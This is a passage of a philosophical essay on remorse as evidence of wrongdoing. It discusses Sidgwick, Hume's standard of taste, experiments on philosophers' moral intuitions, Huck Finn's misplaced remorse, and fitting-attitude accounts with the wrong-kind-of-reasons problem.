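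How much weight Ruth should give to her remorse depends on how often she feels it without having done wrong. Suppose she would feel remorse after eight in ten of her wrong acts and two in ten of her innocent ones. Feeling remorse then multiplies the odds that she did wrong by four, so even odds become four to one. Suppose her sister, who is scrupulous, would feel it after nine in ten wrong acts and eight in ten innocent ones. Her remorse multiplies the odds by only nine-eighths, so she should give it little weight. Its absence, though rare, is more informative, because she is half as likely to feel no remorse after a wrong act as after an innocent one.

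Replacing these numbers with real ones would require knowing which of Ruth's acts were wrong by some means other than her remorse. This is the clearest practical difference between the two uses of remorse. If remorse defined wrongness, the figures would be ten in ten and none in ten for everybody, and nobody could check them. Remorse used as evidence has an error rate, and Ruth can try to find hers by comparing what she felt with what she concludes when she considers the promise, the old man's needs and her reasons for staying at home.

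She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she feels remorse because she has already decided that she did wrong, the remorse gives her no additional reason for that decision. It is new evidence only to the extent that it came before her conclusion or persisted despite an opposite one. In that case, Sidgwick's example suggests that she can ask whether she feels that she wronged the old man, or only the discomfort of having departed from a habit. Introspection may not give her a clear answer, but asking this at least brings her attention back to what she did.

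Sidgwick thought it natural that confidence in a moral belief should depend partly on whether others agree, but he did not see this as a reason to equate the belief with their agreement. If several people who know about the promise and have nothing to gain all think Ruth is being too hard on herself, she has reason to doubt her remorse, though neither their opinion nor her remorse determines whether she did wrong.

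## The comparison of conscience with a trained ear

Some philosophers have thought that people detect wrong acts much as a musician hears a wrong note. A violin teacher winces when a pupil plays a note slightly flat. She hears the mistake without applying a rule, and if the pupil asked which rule he had broken, she might simply play the note again in tune. The Earl of Shaftesbury wrote that the mind has its own eye and ear for the conduct of other minds, and that it finds harmony and discord there as truly as in music. On this view, practice and good teaching can refine a conscience as they refine an ear, and a person with a well-trained conscience can know that an act is wrong without being able to say why.

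Comparing conscience to a trained ear avoids the main fault of defining wrongness by remorse, because it allows conscience to be mistaken. A music teacher may wince at a note that is in tune, and a person may likewise feel remorse for an act that was not wrong. The comparison also gives people a reason to trust some consciences more than others, since some are better trained.

### What makes an ear trustworthy

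People trust the teacher's ear because years of training have improved it and because other trained musicians usually agree with her. Most importantly, they can check it without relying on anyone's hearing. Without such a check, nobody could tell whether training had improved her ear or merely changed it, and musicians might agree only because they had similar teachers.

Suppose three critics all answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Each critic is right seven times in ten on such questions, and either answer was equally likely beforehand. If they make their mistakes independently, the odds that they are right are 0.7³ to 0.3³, or about thirteen to one. If two of them took their opinion from the third, the odds are seven to three, the same as for one critic alone. People brought up together tend to share moral opinions, so their agreement about Ruth is weaker evidence than it would be if they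 had formed their opinions independently.

For pitch, the check is the frequency of the sound. Orchestras usually tune to an A of 440 vibrations a second. If the pupil plays 434, the difference in cents (hundredths of a semitone) is

> 1200 × log₂(440 / 434) ≈ 24,

so he is about a quarter of a semitone flat. A cheap tuning device will report this to someone who cannot hear any difference. With enough such readings, one could find out how often the teacher is right and whether she has improved since last year.

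Musicians settled on 440 vibrations a second for an A by agreement, and the device does not show that an A *ought* to have that frequency. Many groups that play eighteenth-century music tune about a semitone lower. A choir singing a pure major third makes it about 14 cents narrower than the same interval on a piano, and each is in tune by its own standard. So even for pitch, measurement only establishes how far a note is from a standard people have chosen.

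Harmony and style depend much more on convention. A student of eighteenth-century counterpoint learns to hear a mistake when two voices move together while staying a fifth apart. Medieval singers used these parallel fifths deliberately, and so do rock guitarists. The student's ear has improved, since she now notices fifths she used to miss, and her fellow students will agree with her. But no measurement of the sound would show that she is right and the guitarist is wrong.

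If morality resembles harmony, a trained conscience detects departures from the standards of the people who trained it. Some standards of conduct clearly work this way. Sidgwick describes a code of honour and politeness that public opinion enforces, and that differs at any one time between classes, professions and social circles. A good host readily notices breaches of it. But Sidgwick adds that reflective people who obey this code do not regard it as unconditionally binding or confuse it with morality. If Ruth's conscience were only an ear for local manners, its verdict would no longer apply to her once she moved to a place where people took promises lightly.

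Someone who thinks morality resembles pitch has to say what corresponds to frequency. A utilitarian can suggest an act's effect on general happiness, which is at least independent of anybody's conscience. But people who reject utilitarianism will reject this measure, often because their consciences disagree with it. They think, for example, that Ruth did wrong even if her empty Sundays made nobody less happy. A musician who disagreed with a tuning device she knew was working would normally conclude that her ear was at fault. In ethics, people disagree about whether to correct the conscience or the measure.

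### Hume's wine tasters

David Hume looked for a comparable check on literary criticism in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen judge a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them. When the company empties the cask, however, they find an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

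The key found in the cask proved the kinsmen right even to people who had tasted nothing unusual. Hume points out that the two men would have had equally fine palates if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been much harder to prove. He thought general rules of art serve the same purpose in criticism as the key. Critics derive these rules from works that have kept pleasing readers in different countries and centuries, and can use them to show a bad critic that he has missed something.

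Hume then says that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense and a delicate taste, have practised on many works and compared them with one another, and are free from prejudice. He thought such people were rare, but he insisted that whether a given person is one of them is a question of fact that people can debate using evidence. His true judges are more concrete than the imagined impartial spectator of later moral theories, since one could hope to meet them.

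However, the key shows only that the wine contained iron and leather, not that they made it worse. A drinker who enjoyed a hint of iron could examine the key, admit that the kinsmen had better palates than his own, and still prefer that cask.

Conscience can sometimes be checked in this limited way. Suppose an experienced nurse watches a patient sign his house over to his son and feels that something is wrong. A week later, she finds a letter in which the son threatened never to visit again unless his father signed. The letter confirms that she had picked up on something real, perhaps a hesitation that others in the room missed. But it cannot show that it is wrong to get a house from a sick man by threatening him, because she has to know that already for the letter to vindicate her.

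Much of what people call moral sensitivity may consist in noticing things such as fear, reluctance or an evasive answer. A person can get better at this, and later events can show whether she was right. Ruth might have been less careless if she had noticed that the old man grew anxious when he was alone, although he could not have told her so. The comparison with a trained ear works well for this kind of noticing, but less well for the step from noticing that someone is anxious to judging that one ought not to leave him.

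Hume also accepted that true judges will sometimes differ without any of them being at fault. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no point in trying to prove one of these preferences correct. He allowed less variation in moral feelings, although he explained both taste and morality by feeling. If a poet from another age described vicious conduct without blaming it, Hume counted this as a real defect in the poem, and he thought that a reader who was confident of his own moral standard would rightly refuse to set that standard aside.

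### "Moral sense" or "reason"

Sidgwick chose his terms to keep blameless differences of this sort out of ethics altogether. He admitted that the term "moral sense" has something to recommend it. Many people think that we judge particular acts without deducing our verdicts from a principle. If they are right, he says, knowing that an act is wrong is more like perceiving something than like grasping a mathematical axiom. The violin teacher is a good model for this kind of knowledge.

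But Sidgwick thought the word "sense" suggests a capacity for "feelings which may vary from A to B without either being in error". That would let Anna and Ben both be right about Ruth, a conclusion he had already rejected. He therefore called the moral faculty "reason", though he did not mean that people always reach moral judgments by reasoning or that those judgments are always correct. In a footnote, he explained that by "cognition" he meant only an apparent cognition, a state of mind that appears valid but may not be.

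Sidgwick's objection is stronger against some senses than others. When two people disagree about a smell, perhaps neither is mistaken, but the pupil is mistaken if he hears his 434 Hz note as an in-tune A, and hearing is also a sense. Sidgwick's argument therefore rules out comparing conscience with a liking for certain styles of music, but allows a comparison with an ear for pitch. He was objecting to what the word "sense" suggests, and this passage does not show that moral knowledge could not be a kind of perception.

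He also had good reason not to identify the moral faculty with any single feeling. One person does what is right out of reverence for an authority, another out of self-respect or sympathy, and another because virtue strikes him as beautiful. Sidgwick observes that these feelings can change quickly even in one person, while the judgment about what is right stays the same. Similarly, the violin teacher might find a flat note painful one day and funny the next, but still judge it to be flat.

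Sidgwick's further ground for preferring "reason" is that moral judgments are implicitly general. Someone who condemns a particular act is normally committed to condemning any other act of the same kind, even if she had only the one act in mind. We can therefore test a conscience without an equivalent of the tuning device. If kitchen scales show two different weights for the same bag of flour, we know they were wrong at least once, even if we don't know how much the flour weighs. Similarly, if a person condemns an act on one occasion and excuses an identical act on another, at least one of her judgments is mistaken. The test can show that a conscience is unreliable, but it cannot prove that one is accurate, because a conscience, like scales, can be consistently wrong.

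### Experiments on professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers a test of this kind. They showed people pairs of imaginary cases and varied which came first. In one case, Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one. In another, Push, he saves the five by pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path. Philosophers disagree about whether these acts are morally different. Those who see a difference often appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Whichever side is right, the order in which people read the cases should not affect their judgments.

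The order of the cases mattered a good deal. The philosophers rated the two acts as morally equal 54% of the time if they read Switch first and 73% of the time if they read Push first. The figures were 55% and 71% for academics in other subjects, 53% and 68% for people outside universities, and 50% and 75% for philosophers with a doctorate and some competence in ethics. This seems to be because people have fairly firm opinions about Push but not about Switch. After condemning the push, many of them also judge the diversion more harshly, but people who have just approved of the diversion are less inclined to extend that approval to the push.

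The comparison with music does not excuse this influence of order. A good listener *should* hear a note differently after a different chord because both are part of the same piece, but the man on the bridge is not part of the Switch case, and the experimenters just happened to mention him first.

The order of the cases also affected the principles that philosophers might use to correct unsteady reactions. Of those who had read Switch before Push, 62% went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. They may have adjusted the principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

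Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was Switch, and the other was either Push or Drop, a variant in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to different versions of the case.

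| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch equally | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch equally | 46% | 70% |

These figures combine philosophers and non-philosophers, because the order effects in the two groups did not differ significantly. Since 4 means neither good nor bad, the average verdict on Switch went from mildly favourable to mildly unfavourable. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The order effect on Push was much smaller, at 0.18.

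Thinking for longer did not make people less sensitive to the order of the cases. People told to reflect took about twice as long, and the instruction did affect their answers, since 39% of them rated the two acts equally, against 54% of the others. But the order influenced them as much as it influenced everyone else. It also influenced philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems no less than those who did not. Among professors specialising in ethics, the proportion rating the acts equally rose from 26% to 56% depending on the order, while among other philosophers it rose only from 42% to 52%. There were just 99 specialists, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance, so these results do not show that studying ethics makes people less steady.

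The same participants also considered a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a nuclear accident expected to kill 600. In the disease case, one programme is certain to save 200 people, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die. When the first scenario they saw was worded in terms of deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. So at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently under the other wording.

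This is a striking number, but the trolley results are probably better evidence of moral error. A one-in-four chance of saving 800 people saves 200 on average, the same number as the safe programme. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors should therefore be indifferent, and the wording might break the tie without causing a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested another excuse, that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts who knew this kind of puzzle would presumably have read the numbers as exact. The wording should then have affected them less than other people, they argue, but it did not.

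In the 2015 study, unlike the earlier one, the order of the trolley cases had no significant effect on philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect (59% in one order, 62% in the other). There is therefore better evidence that their verdicts on particular cases are unstable than that their principles are.

### Signs of a benefit

Being steadier than other people would not be enough to make philosophers experts. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that philosophers' intuitions would have to differ from other people's and also be better, meaning less influenced by factors irrelevant to their truth. They found that philosophers' judgments depended about as much as non-philosophers' on whether they imagined themselves or someone else performing the act, but in the opposite direction. If so, the philosophers' intuitions differed from other people's but were no better.

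Expertise on one specific question did not seem to help much either. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate. The experts' judgments still varied with their personalities, which should have no bearing on whether people are free.

The best evidence of some benefit comes from Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which reports a preregistered experiment testing moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that will divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do so when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers.

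Across all five scenarios, however, framing influenced both groups, and the somewhat smaller effect on philosophers could have been due to chance. The wording of the disease-type problem clearly affected the philosophers. One of the experimenters told a reader that the philosophers' advantage on the disease-type problem would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their advantage on the shark problem would not, though he still expected it to replicate. The experimenters also found no sign, in either group, of the difference between imagining oneself and imagining someone else that Tobia and his colleagues had reported, and they suspect that it does not exist.

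Philosophical training may protect people against some irrelevant influences, but nobody can yet predict which ones without an experiment. Horvath and Wiegmann say this offers little comfort to philosophers who want to rely on their intuitions generally. Similarly, a musician whose training had corrected her hearing of some intervals but not others would at least need to know which ones before relying on her ear.

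### Whether philosophers have had the right training

Defenders of the trained conscience can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people. A professor of music theory may know far more about intervals than an orchestral violinist and still play out of tune. Academic philosophers spend most of their time constructing arguments and criticising other people's, and they seem to be good at it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than others on short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and a study in which philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers at evaluating evidence. But these skills need not make anyone quicker to notice that a frightened patient has not really consented.

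Perhaps the right people to test would be nurses, magistrates or mediators, who regularly make moral decisions about people in front of them. One reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's summary doubted that written dilemmas could identify moral experts at all, since their expertise might lie in how they act. This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions about conscience in general from the experiments. But it leaves little support for the claim that a trained conscience is reliable, because nobody has tested most of the people the claim now relies on. Practical experience does not guarantee reliability either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which intelligence analysts, who assess risks for a living, were *more* susceptible than college students to the wording of the disease problem.

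They suggest that training with feedback might work better than instruction and reflection. This is plausible, since musicians learn this way, but people rarely get the right sort of feedback on their moral reactions. A nurse who gives a patient too much of a drug can see his blood pressure fall. If she wrongly hides a bad diagnosis from him, she may see only that he is cheerful and his family is grateful. Adjusting her conscience to such responses would make it better at predicting gratitude. Similarly, if Ruth adjusted her conscience in response to her neighbour's thanks, it would trouble her less the next time she stayed at home.

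## Huckleberry Finn and other cases of misplaced remorse

Bad teaching can make a person feel remorse for doing the right thing. If this ever happens, a wrong act can't be defined as one that the person who did it would feel remorse for after thinking it over. The definition also fails if someone does wrong, thinks it over and feels no remorse. Philosophers have described cases of both kinds, and defenders of the definition can respond to each.

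### Huck and Jim

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, helps his friend Jim run away from Miss Watson, who owns him as a slave. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck starts to feel terrible and asks himself what poor Miss Watson ever did to him. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is shocked on behalf of their owner, a man he has never met. He paddles off to report Jim, but loses his eagerness when Jim calls him his only friend, and feels sick when Jim praises him for keeping his promise. Two men hunting for runaways then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck means to tell the truth but can't, and he goes back to the raft convinced he has done wrong.

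In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) points out that all Huck's reasons favour giving Jim up. The only principles Huck knows are those of rural Missouri, where owning slaves is just one kind of ownership. It never occurs to him that a person can't be stolen because a person can't be owned. He has no argument for protecting Jim, only his feeling for him, so he sees his refusal to give Jim up, the best thing he does, as a failure of nerve. He is in pain about his act and believes it was wrong, which is all that remorse requires, so he feels remorse for something that was not wrong.

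A defender of the criterion might say that Huck has not thought it over properly, but thinking made him miserable. He had hardly considered what he was doing until Jim grew excited about being free, and more thought along the same lines would make him feel worse. He would need better premises, and a defender who supplies them is relying on the remorse of an idealised Huck rather than the real one. A defender could instead accept that helping Jim was wrong for Huck. By the same reasoning, turning Jim in would have been innocent for Huck, as it would for anyone who sincerely believed in slavery.

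Back on the raft, Huck asks himself whether he would feel better if he had given Jim up, and decides that he would feel just as bad. This raises a further problem for the definition. If any pain at one's own conduct counts as remorse, then helping Jim and betraying him were both wrong, and Huck had no innocent choice. If the pain counts only when it comes with a belief that one did wrong, Huck would feel remorse for helping Jim but not for betraying him, since he thought betraying him was right. The definition would then mistakenly classify helping Jim as wrong and betraying him as not wrong.

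Twain later described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Huck could not use a criterion that counted only the pain from the sound heart, because he cannot tell which pain that is. Later in the book he feels to blame for something he knows he had no part in, and he concludes that a person's conscience has no sense and will torment him whatever he does.

### The widow and the lorry driver

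In *Conscience Is Learned*, an extract from his *Moral Science* (1869), the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain discussed Hindu widows whose society expected them to burn themselves with their husbands' corpses. He claimed that if others stopped a widow from doing this, she often felt all the pangs of remorse and lived in misery afterwards. Bain presented this as common knowledge and quoted no widow, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a finding.

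The widow's remorse is odd because she did not do anything. A defender can say that the definition covers only acts and so does not apply to her survival, or that what she feels is grief and disgrace. Neither reply works if we change the case slightly, so that a widow runs away the night before the cremation, lives to be eighty, and always believes that she betrayed her husband. She did something, it pains her, and she thinks it was wrong, so the definition implies that it was wrong of her to run away.

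Bernard Williams's lorry driver is harder to classify. He is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when he kills a child who runs into the road. Williams called what the driver feels agent-regret. Any witness can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes the feeling as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. People who comfort the driver rightly tell him that it was not his fault. Yet Williams insists, in a passage that Voyiakis discusses, that the driver's special relation to the death "cannot merely be eliminated" by that consideration.

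Whether the driver feels remorse without having done wrong depends on what he believes. If he knows that he did nothing wrong, his pain lacks the belief that remorse includes, and the definition correctly implies no wrongdoing. Agent-regret alone therefore does not refute the definition. But a driver in his position may not distinguish agent-regret from remorse. If he comes to believe, falsely, that a careful driver would have stopped in time, he feels remorse, and the definition implies that he did wrong.

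Most people would nevertheless think it strange if the driver felt no more than a passer-by. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* calls guilt "indirect" when people feel it without finding any ethical fault in what they did, and includes the guilt of belonging to a group that has harmed others. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should look for ways to respond to accidental harm without blaming the person who caused it. If that is right, some distress about one's own conduct can be appropriate even when the conduct was faultless.

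### Wrongdoers without remorse

Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had seen a thousand corpses lying side by side and remained decent. He told his doctor that destroying the Jews would be a great burden to him. Bennett concludes that Himmler had sympathies, but that his wicked morality overrode them. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind, but he believed that he was doing his duty and felt no remorse for the wrong he did.

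A defender could reply that Himmler's nausea was remorse he refused to recognise. This is possible, but nausea on its own is a poor sign of wrongdoing. Huck felt sick when he was about to do what he thought was right, and an army medic might feel sick after a necessary amputation. We interpret Himmler's nausea as guilt because we already know what he did.

A wrongdoer who is content is even harder to explain away. Suppose a landlord keeps his tenants' deposits by inventing damage. He thinks about it often, because he enjoys the memory, and he sleeps well. A defender of the criterion might predict that he would feel remorse if he met a family who had to sleep in their car because of him. Perhaps he would, but if he met them and felt nothing, nobody would conclude that the money was rightfully his.

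Changing how much remorse an act must cause before it counts as wrong would not fix the definition. A higher threshold would clear some people who are too hard on themselves, but it would also excuse more people who feel too little remorse. No threshold would count the landlord's act as wrong without also counting Huck's, because Huck is so miserable that he almost wishes he were dead and the landlord feels nothing.

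### How people come to feel remorse

Bain thought that remorse comes from education under authority. Parents, teachers and the law forbid certain acts and punish people who do them, so a child learns to connect those acts with pain. After enough repetition she finds the acts themselves repugnant, even when no punishment is likely. Bain compared this to the love of money, which people first want for what it buys and later for its own sake. An adult's conscience may seem independent of any authority, but Bain thought every conscience depends on authority at first.

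If Bain is right, what a person feels remorse for depends largely on what others punished. Bain accepted this conclusion. He observed that a gentleman may feel more remorse for breaking the code of honour than for breaking the moral law, and that a society can make any act, however trivial, a matter of conscience. He thought the moral sentiment remains weak where parents neglect this training. His account therefore explains the landlord's case as well as those of Huck and the widow.

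Remorse is limited evidence of wrongness. If a thousand Missourians would all feel remorse for helping a runaway slave, we learn that Missouri punished people for it, but we could have learned that from one of them. To find out whether the punishment was just, we have to look at slavery itself.

The notes to one edition of Bain's text quote the psychologist Solomon Asch's objection that people sometimes feel they have done wrong though they face no punishment, and sometimes expect punishment without feeling they have done wrong. Bain can explain the first case, because he thinks the aversion outlasts the threat, but he has more trouble with the second. If teachers punish a child every day for speaking her parents' language, she may come to hate the school rather than the language. Whether punishment leads to remorse seems to depend partly on whether people accept that the punisher has a good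 reason. If so, remorse is partly a result of the learner's own judgment.

Charles Darwin proposed a different origin of remorse in *The Descent of Man* (1871). Social animals have lasting instincts, such as sympathy and a desire for the approval of their companions. Hunger or anger may be stronger for a while, but it fades once satisfied and is then hard to recall vividly. A man who robs a friend in a moment of greed soon loses the greed but still cares about his friend. When he compares his past greed with this lasting concern, he is dissatisfied with himself. Darwin also imagined a swallow that flies south and leaves her chicks behind because the urge to migrate is briefly stronger than her attachment to them. He thought that if she could picture them dying of cold once her journey was over, she would feel an agony of remorse.

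On this account, remorse should be fairly reliable about impulsive harm to companions but much less reliable about planned cruelty to strangers. Darwin also thought that animals with different social instincts would acquire a different conscience. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Sidgwick, in *The theory of evolution in its application to practice* (1876), took the core of truth in Darwin's view to be that the moral sense mainly serves to enforce the habits without which no society could exist. Keeping promises is plausibly one of these habits, so Ruth has some reason to trust the twinge she feels about her empty Sundays. Slave societies have lasted for centuries, so refusing to own slaves is not one of them, and it is unsurprising that people in those societies felt little remorse about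 slavery.

The theologian James Martineau, in *Types of Ethical Theory*, warned that a history of moral feeling may explain the wrong thing unless its author first describes that feeling accurately. For example, Darwin's swallow would suffer, but it is unclear why she would think she had done *wrong* rather than wish she had stayed. Martineau believed that people feel honour to be higher than appetite because it really is higher, and that conscience reveals a moral law without making it. He would then have to explain how Huck's conscience came to reveal a law in favour of slavery. The obvious answer is that Missouri society corrupted it, but Martineau would then need Bain's account to explain the mistakes of conscience.

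Bain and Darwin can both be right about Huck, and together they explain why he expects to feel equally bad whatever he does. He suffers if he helps Jim, because of what people taught him about property, and also if he gives Jim up, because he goes on caring about his friend after the moment has passed. Bennett thinks Huck should have used his sympathies to test his principles, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But Bennett does not trust sympathy unconditionally. If a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor, she would probably be wrong to give in.

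### Remorse that an act merits

These cases all suggest the same repair. Huck feels remorse and should not, while Himmler felt none and should have:

> An act is wrong if and only if it would be fitting for the person who did it to feel remorse for it.

A reaction is fitting when its object merits it, whether or not anyone has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* notes that a person can be blameworthy without anybody knowing it, so Ruth's secret is no longer a difficulty. It adds that some reactions are fitting only for certain people. A shameful act merits shame from the person who did it, not from just anyone. Likewise, a stranger who learns what Ruth did can fittingly disapprove but cannot fittingly feel remorse.

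The idea goes back at least to the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill tied wrongness to deserving the reproaches of one's conscience in order to separate duty from what is merely admirable. People may admire a neighbour who spends every weekend on charity work, and think a little less of one who never does, without thinking that the second ought to suffer for it. Hooker explains that other philosophers have used guilt, resentment and indignation in the same way, to distinguish morality from etiquette, club rules, law and self-interest. For example, a chess player who throws away a winning position deserves criticism but not hostility.

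Hooker adds that guilt is warranted only if the person had no excuse. Suppose Ruth missed her Sunday visits because she received a forged letter cancelling them. If we still want to say that she acted wrongly but blamelessly in breaking her promise, we must ask whether remorse would be fitting for someone who did the same thing without that excuse. If we would rather say that she did nothing wrong, we can simply ask whether remorse would be fitting for her.

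Later philosophers extended the idea from wrongness to value in general. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) traces this extension to Franz Brentano, who in 1889 called a thing good when it is correct to love it. In 1947, A. C. Ewing defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude" and distinguished the "ought" of fittingness from the "ought" of moral obligation. This distinction stops the regress of reproaches in Mill's account, because Ruth's remorse, like fear of a charging bull, can be fitting without being a moral duty. However, it leaves fittingness itself unexplained.

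Allan Gibbard developed such a view of wrongness in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Roughly, an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. For Gibbard, someone who says a feeling makes sense is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it, not describing a fact. Anna and Ben can therefore disagree about Ruth even if neither currently has any feelings about her, because they accept different norms for guilt.

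Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson are more selective. D'Arms describes their joint book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, as dealing with values such as the funny, the shameful and the enviable. Their most important contribution to the debate about wrongness is a warning about what "fitting" can mean, which they illustrate with envy. But the repair does well on the cases so far:

| | Would the person feel remorse? | Would remorse be fitting? |
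|---|---|---|
| Huck, who hides Jim | Yes | No |
| The widow who runs away | Yes | No |
| The lorry driver | Only if he comes to believe he was at fault | No, though some distress may be |
| Himmler | No | Yes |
| The landlord | No | Yes |

Anyone can fill in the middle column by finding out about the five people, but filling in the last column requires views about slavery, murder and fair dealing.

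This raises the Euthyphro question again. On the common-sense view, remorse is fitting *because* the act was wrong, whereas the repaired definition is supposed to explain the wrongness by the fitting remorse. If remorse is fitting when it accurately represents the act as wrong, then the act must already be wrong. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, denies that emotions are fitting because they represent things accurately, which would leave the defender free to explain fittingness differently. *The alchemists* (2025) criticises D'Arms and Jacobson for grounding certain values in facts about human sentiments while also treating those values as fundamental.

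### A demon who rewards remorse

Suppose a demon will cure a sick child if Ruth feels remorse for having watered her geraniums. She now has an excellent reason to feel remorse, but watering the geraniums was not wrong. If a fitting reaction is one that there is good reason to have, then defining wrong acts as those for which remorse is fitting would wrongly count watering the geraniums among them.

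Roger Crisp had used a similar demon against definitions of value. The demon will inflict severe pain on Crisp unless he prefers a saucer of mud. This threat gives him a reason to prefer the mud but doesn't make the mud valuable. The problem also arises without demons. If a parole board releases only prisoners who feel remorse, an innocent prisoner has a strong reason to feel it.

D'Arms and Jacobson give an example of reasons against a feeling. A rich friend is generous to you, but he will stop if he suspects that you envy him. This gives you good reason not to envy his possessions, and you may also think it mean to be pained by a friend's good fortune, but his possessions are no less enviable. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that an emotion is unfitting from the premise that it would be wrong to feel it. Someone who has done wrong may be so depressed that remorse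 would endanger her life, and her doctor may rightly discourage it even though what she did was wrong.

A defender of the repair therefore has to exclude reasons of the wrong kind. She cannot define the right kind as those that show the act to be wrong, because wrongness is what she is trying to explain. In *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, Nye counts a person's causal involvement in a death as the wrong kind of reason, like the demon's threat, since neither bears on whether the attitude is fitting. This seems right about the lorry driver. But Nye recognises that the account may become circular without an independent way to tell the two kinds of reason apart.

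Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from the attitude itself. Ruth's broken promise is a reason of the first kind for her to feel remorse, and the cure her remorse would bring about is a reason of the second kind. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this distinction is of limited help, partly because facts about an attitude are easy to restate as facts about its object. For example, watering the geraniums has the property of being an act for which remorse would cure a child.

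Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer the idea that a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and appear within it as its ground. If Ruth feels remorse about the Sundays, she feels it on account of her promise, which also justifies it. The sick child would justify remorse about the geraniums, but the remorse would not be about the child. This test works in most cases, but a devious enough demon could require Ruth to feel remorse for the watering on the ground that a child's life depends on her remorse. They admit that their proposal seems to fail in some special cases, and they end by doubting whether the problem can be solved.

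According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, other philosophers think the demon gives Ruth a reason to *try* to feel remorse but no reason to feel it. Similarly, Pascal's wager may give people a reason to get themselves to believe in God without giving them any evidence that God exists. This reply is probably the best one in the case of remorse, because Ruth could not feel real remorse about the geraniums simply by thinking of the reward. She would have to produce the feeling indirectly, perhaps by persuading herself that plants suffer when they are wet.

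But the solution to the demon problem only excludes reasons that people cannot respond to directly. Huck responds directly to the thought that he is helping to take Miss Watson's property. In his view this thought justifies his remorse, and it is also part of the remorse itself. The solution does not show that his reason is a bad one, since showing that requires knowing that Jim is not property.

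### Whether a circular account can still explain anything

In 1939, W. D. Ross objected to defining "good" as "worthy of admiration". Admiration includes the thought that its object is good, and a thing is worthy of that thought only if it is good. The same objection applies to remorse. Write W again for "Ruth's act was wrong". The repaired definition is

> W if and only if it would be fitting for Ruth to feel remorse.

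Her remorse would include the belief that W, and that belief is fitting, in the relevant sense, only if W is true. If wrongness is also enough to make the pain fitting, the formula comes to

> W if and only if W.

The repaired definition improves on the original, under which Ruth could not be mistaken in judging herself innocent. It is true, but it cannot help anyone find out whether she did wrong.

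Ewing replied that people admire a thing for the qualities that make it good, and need not first think "this is good". Likewise, Ruth might be pained simply because she gave her word and left an old man alone. This reply depends on a theory of emotion that many philosophers reject. *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, which also explains wrongness in terms of fitting emotions, acknowledges that the strongest initial opposition may come from those who think guilt involves a judgment about blame.

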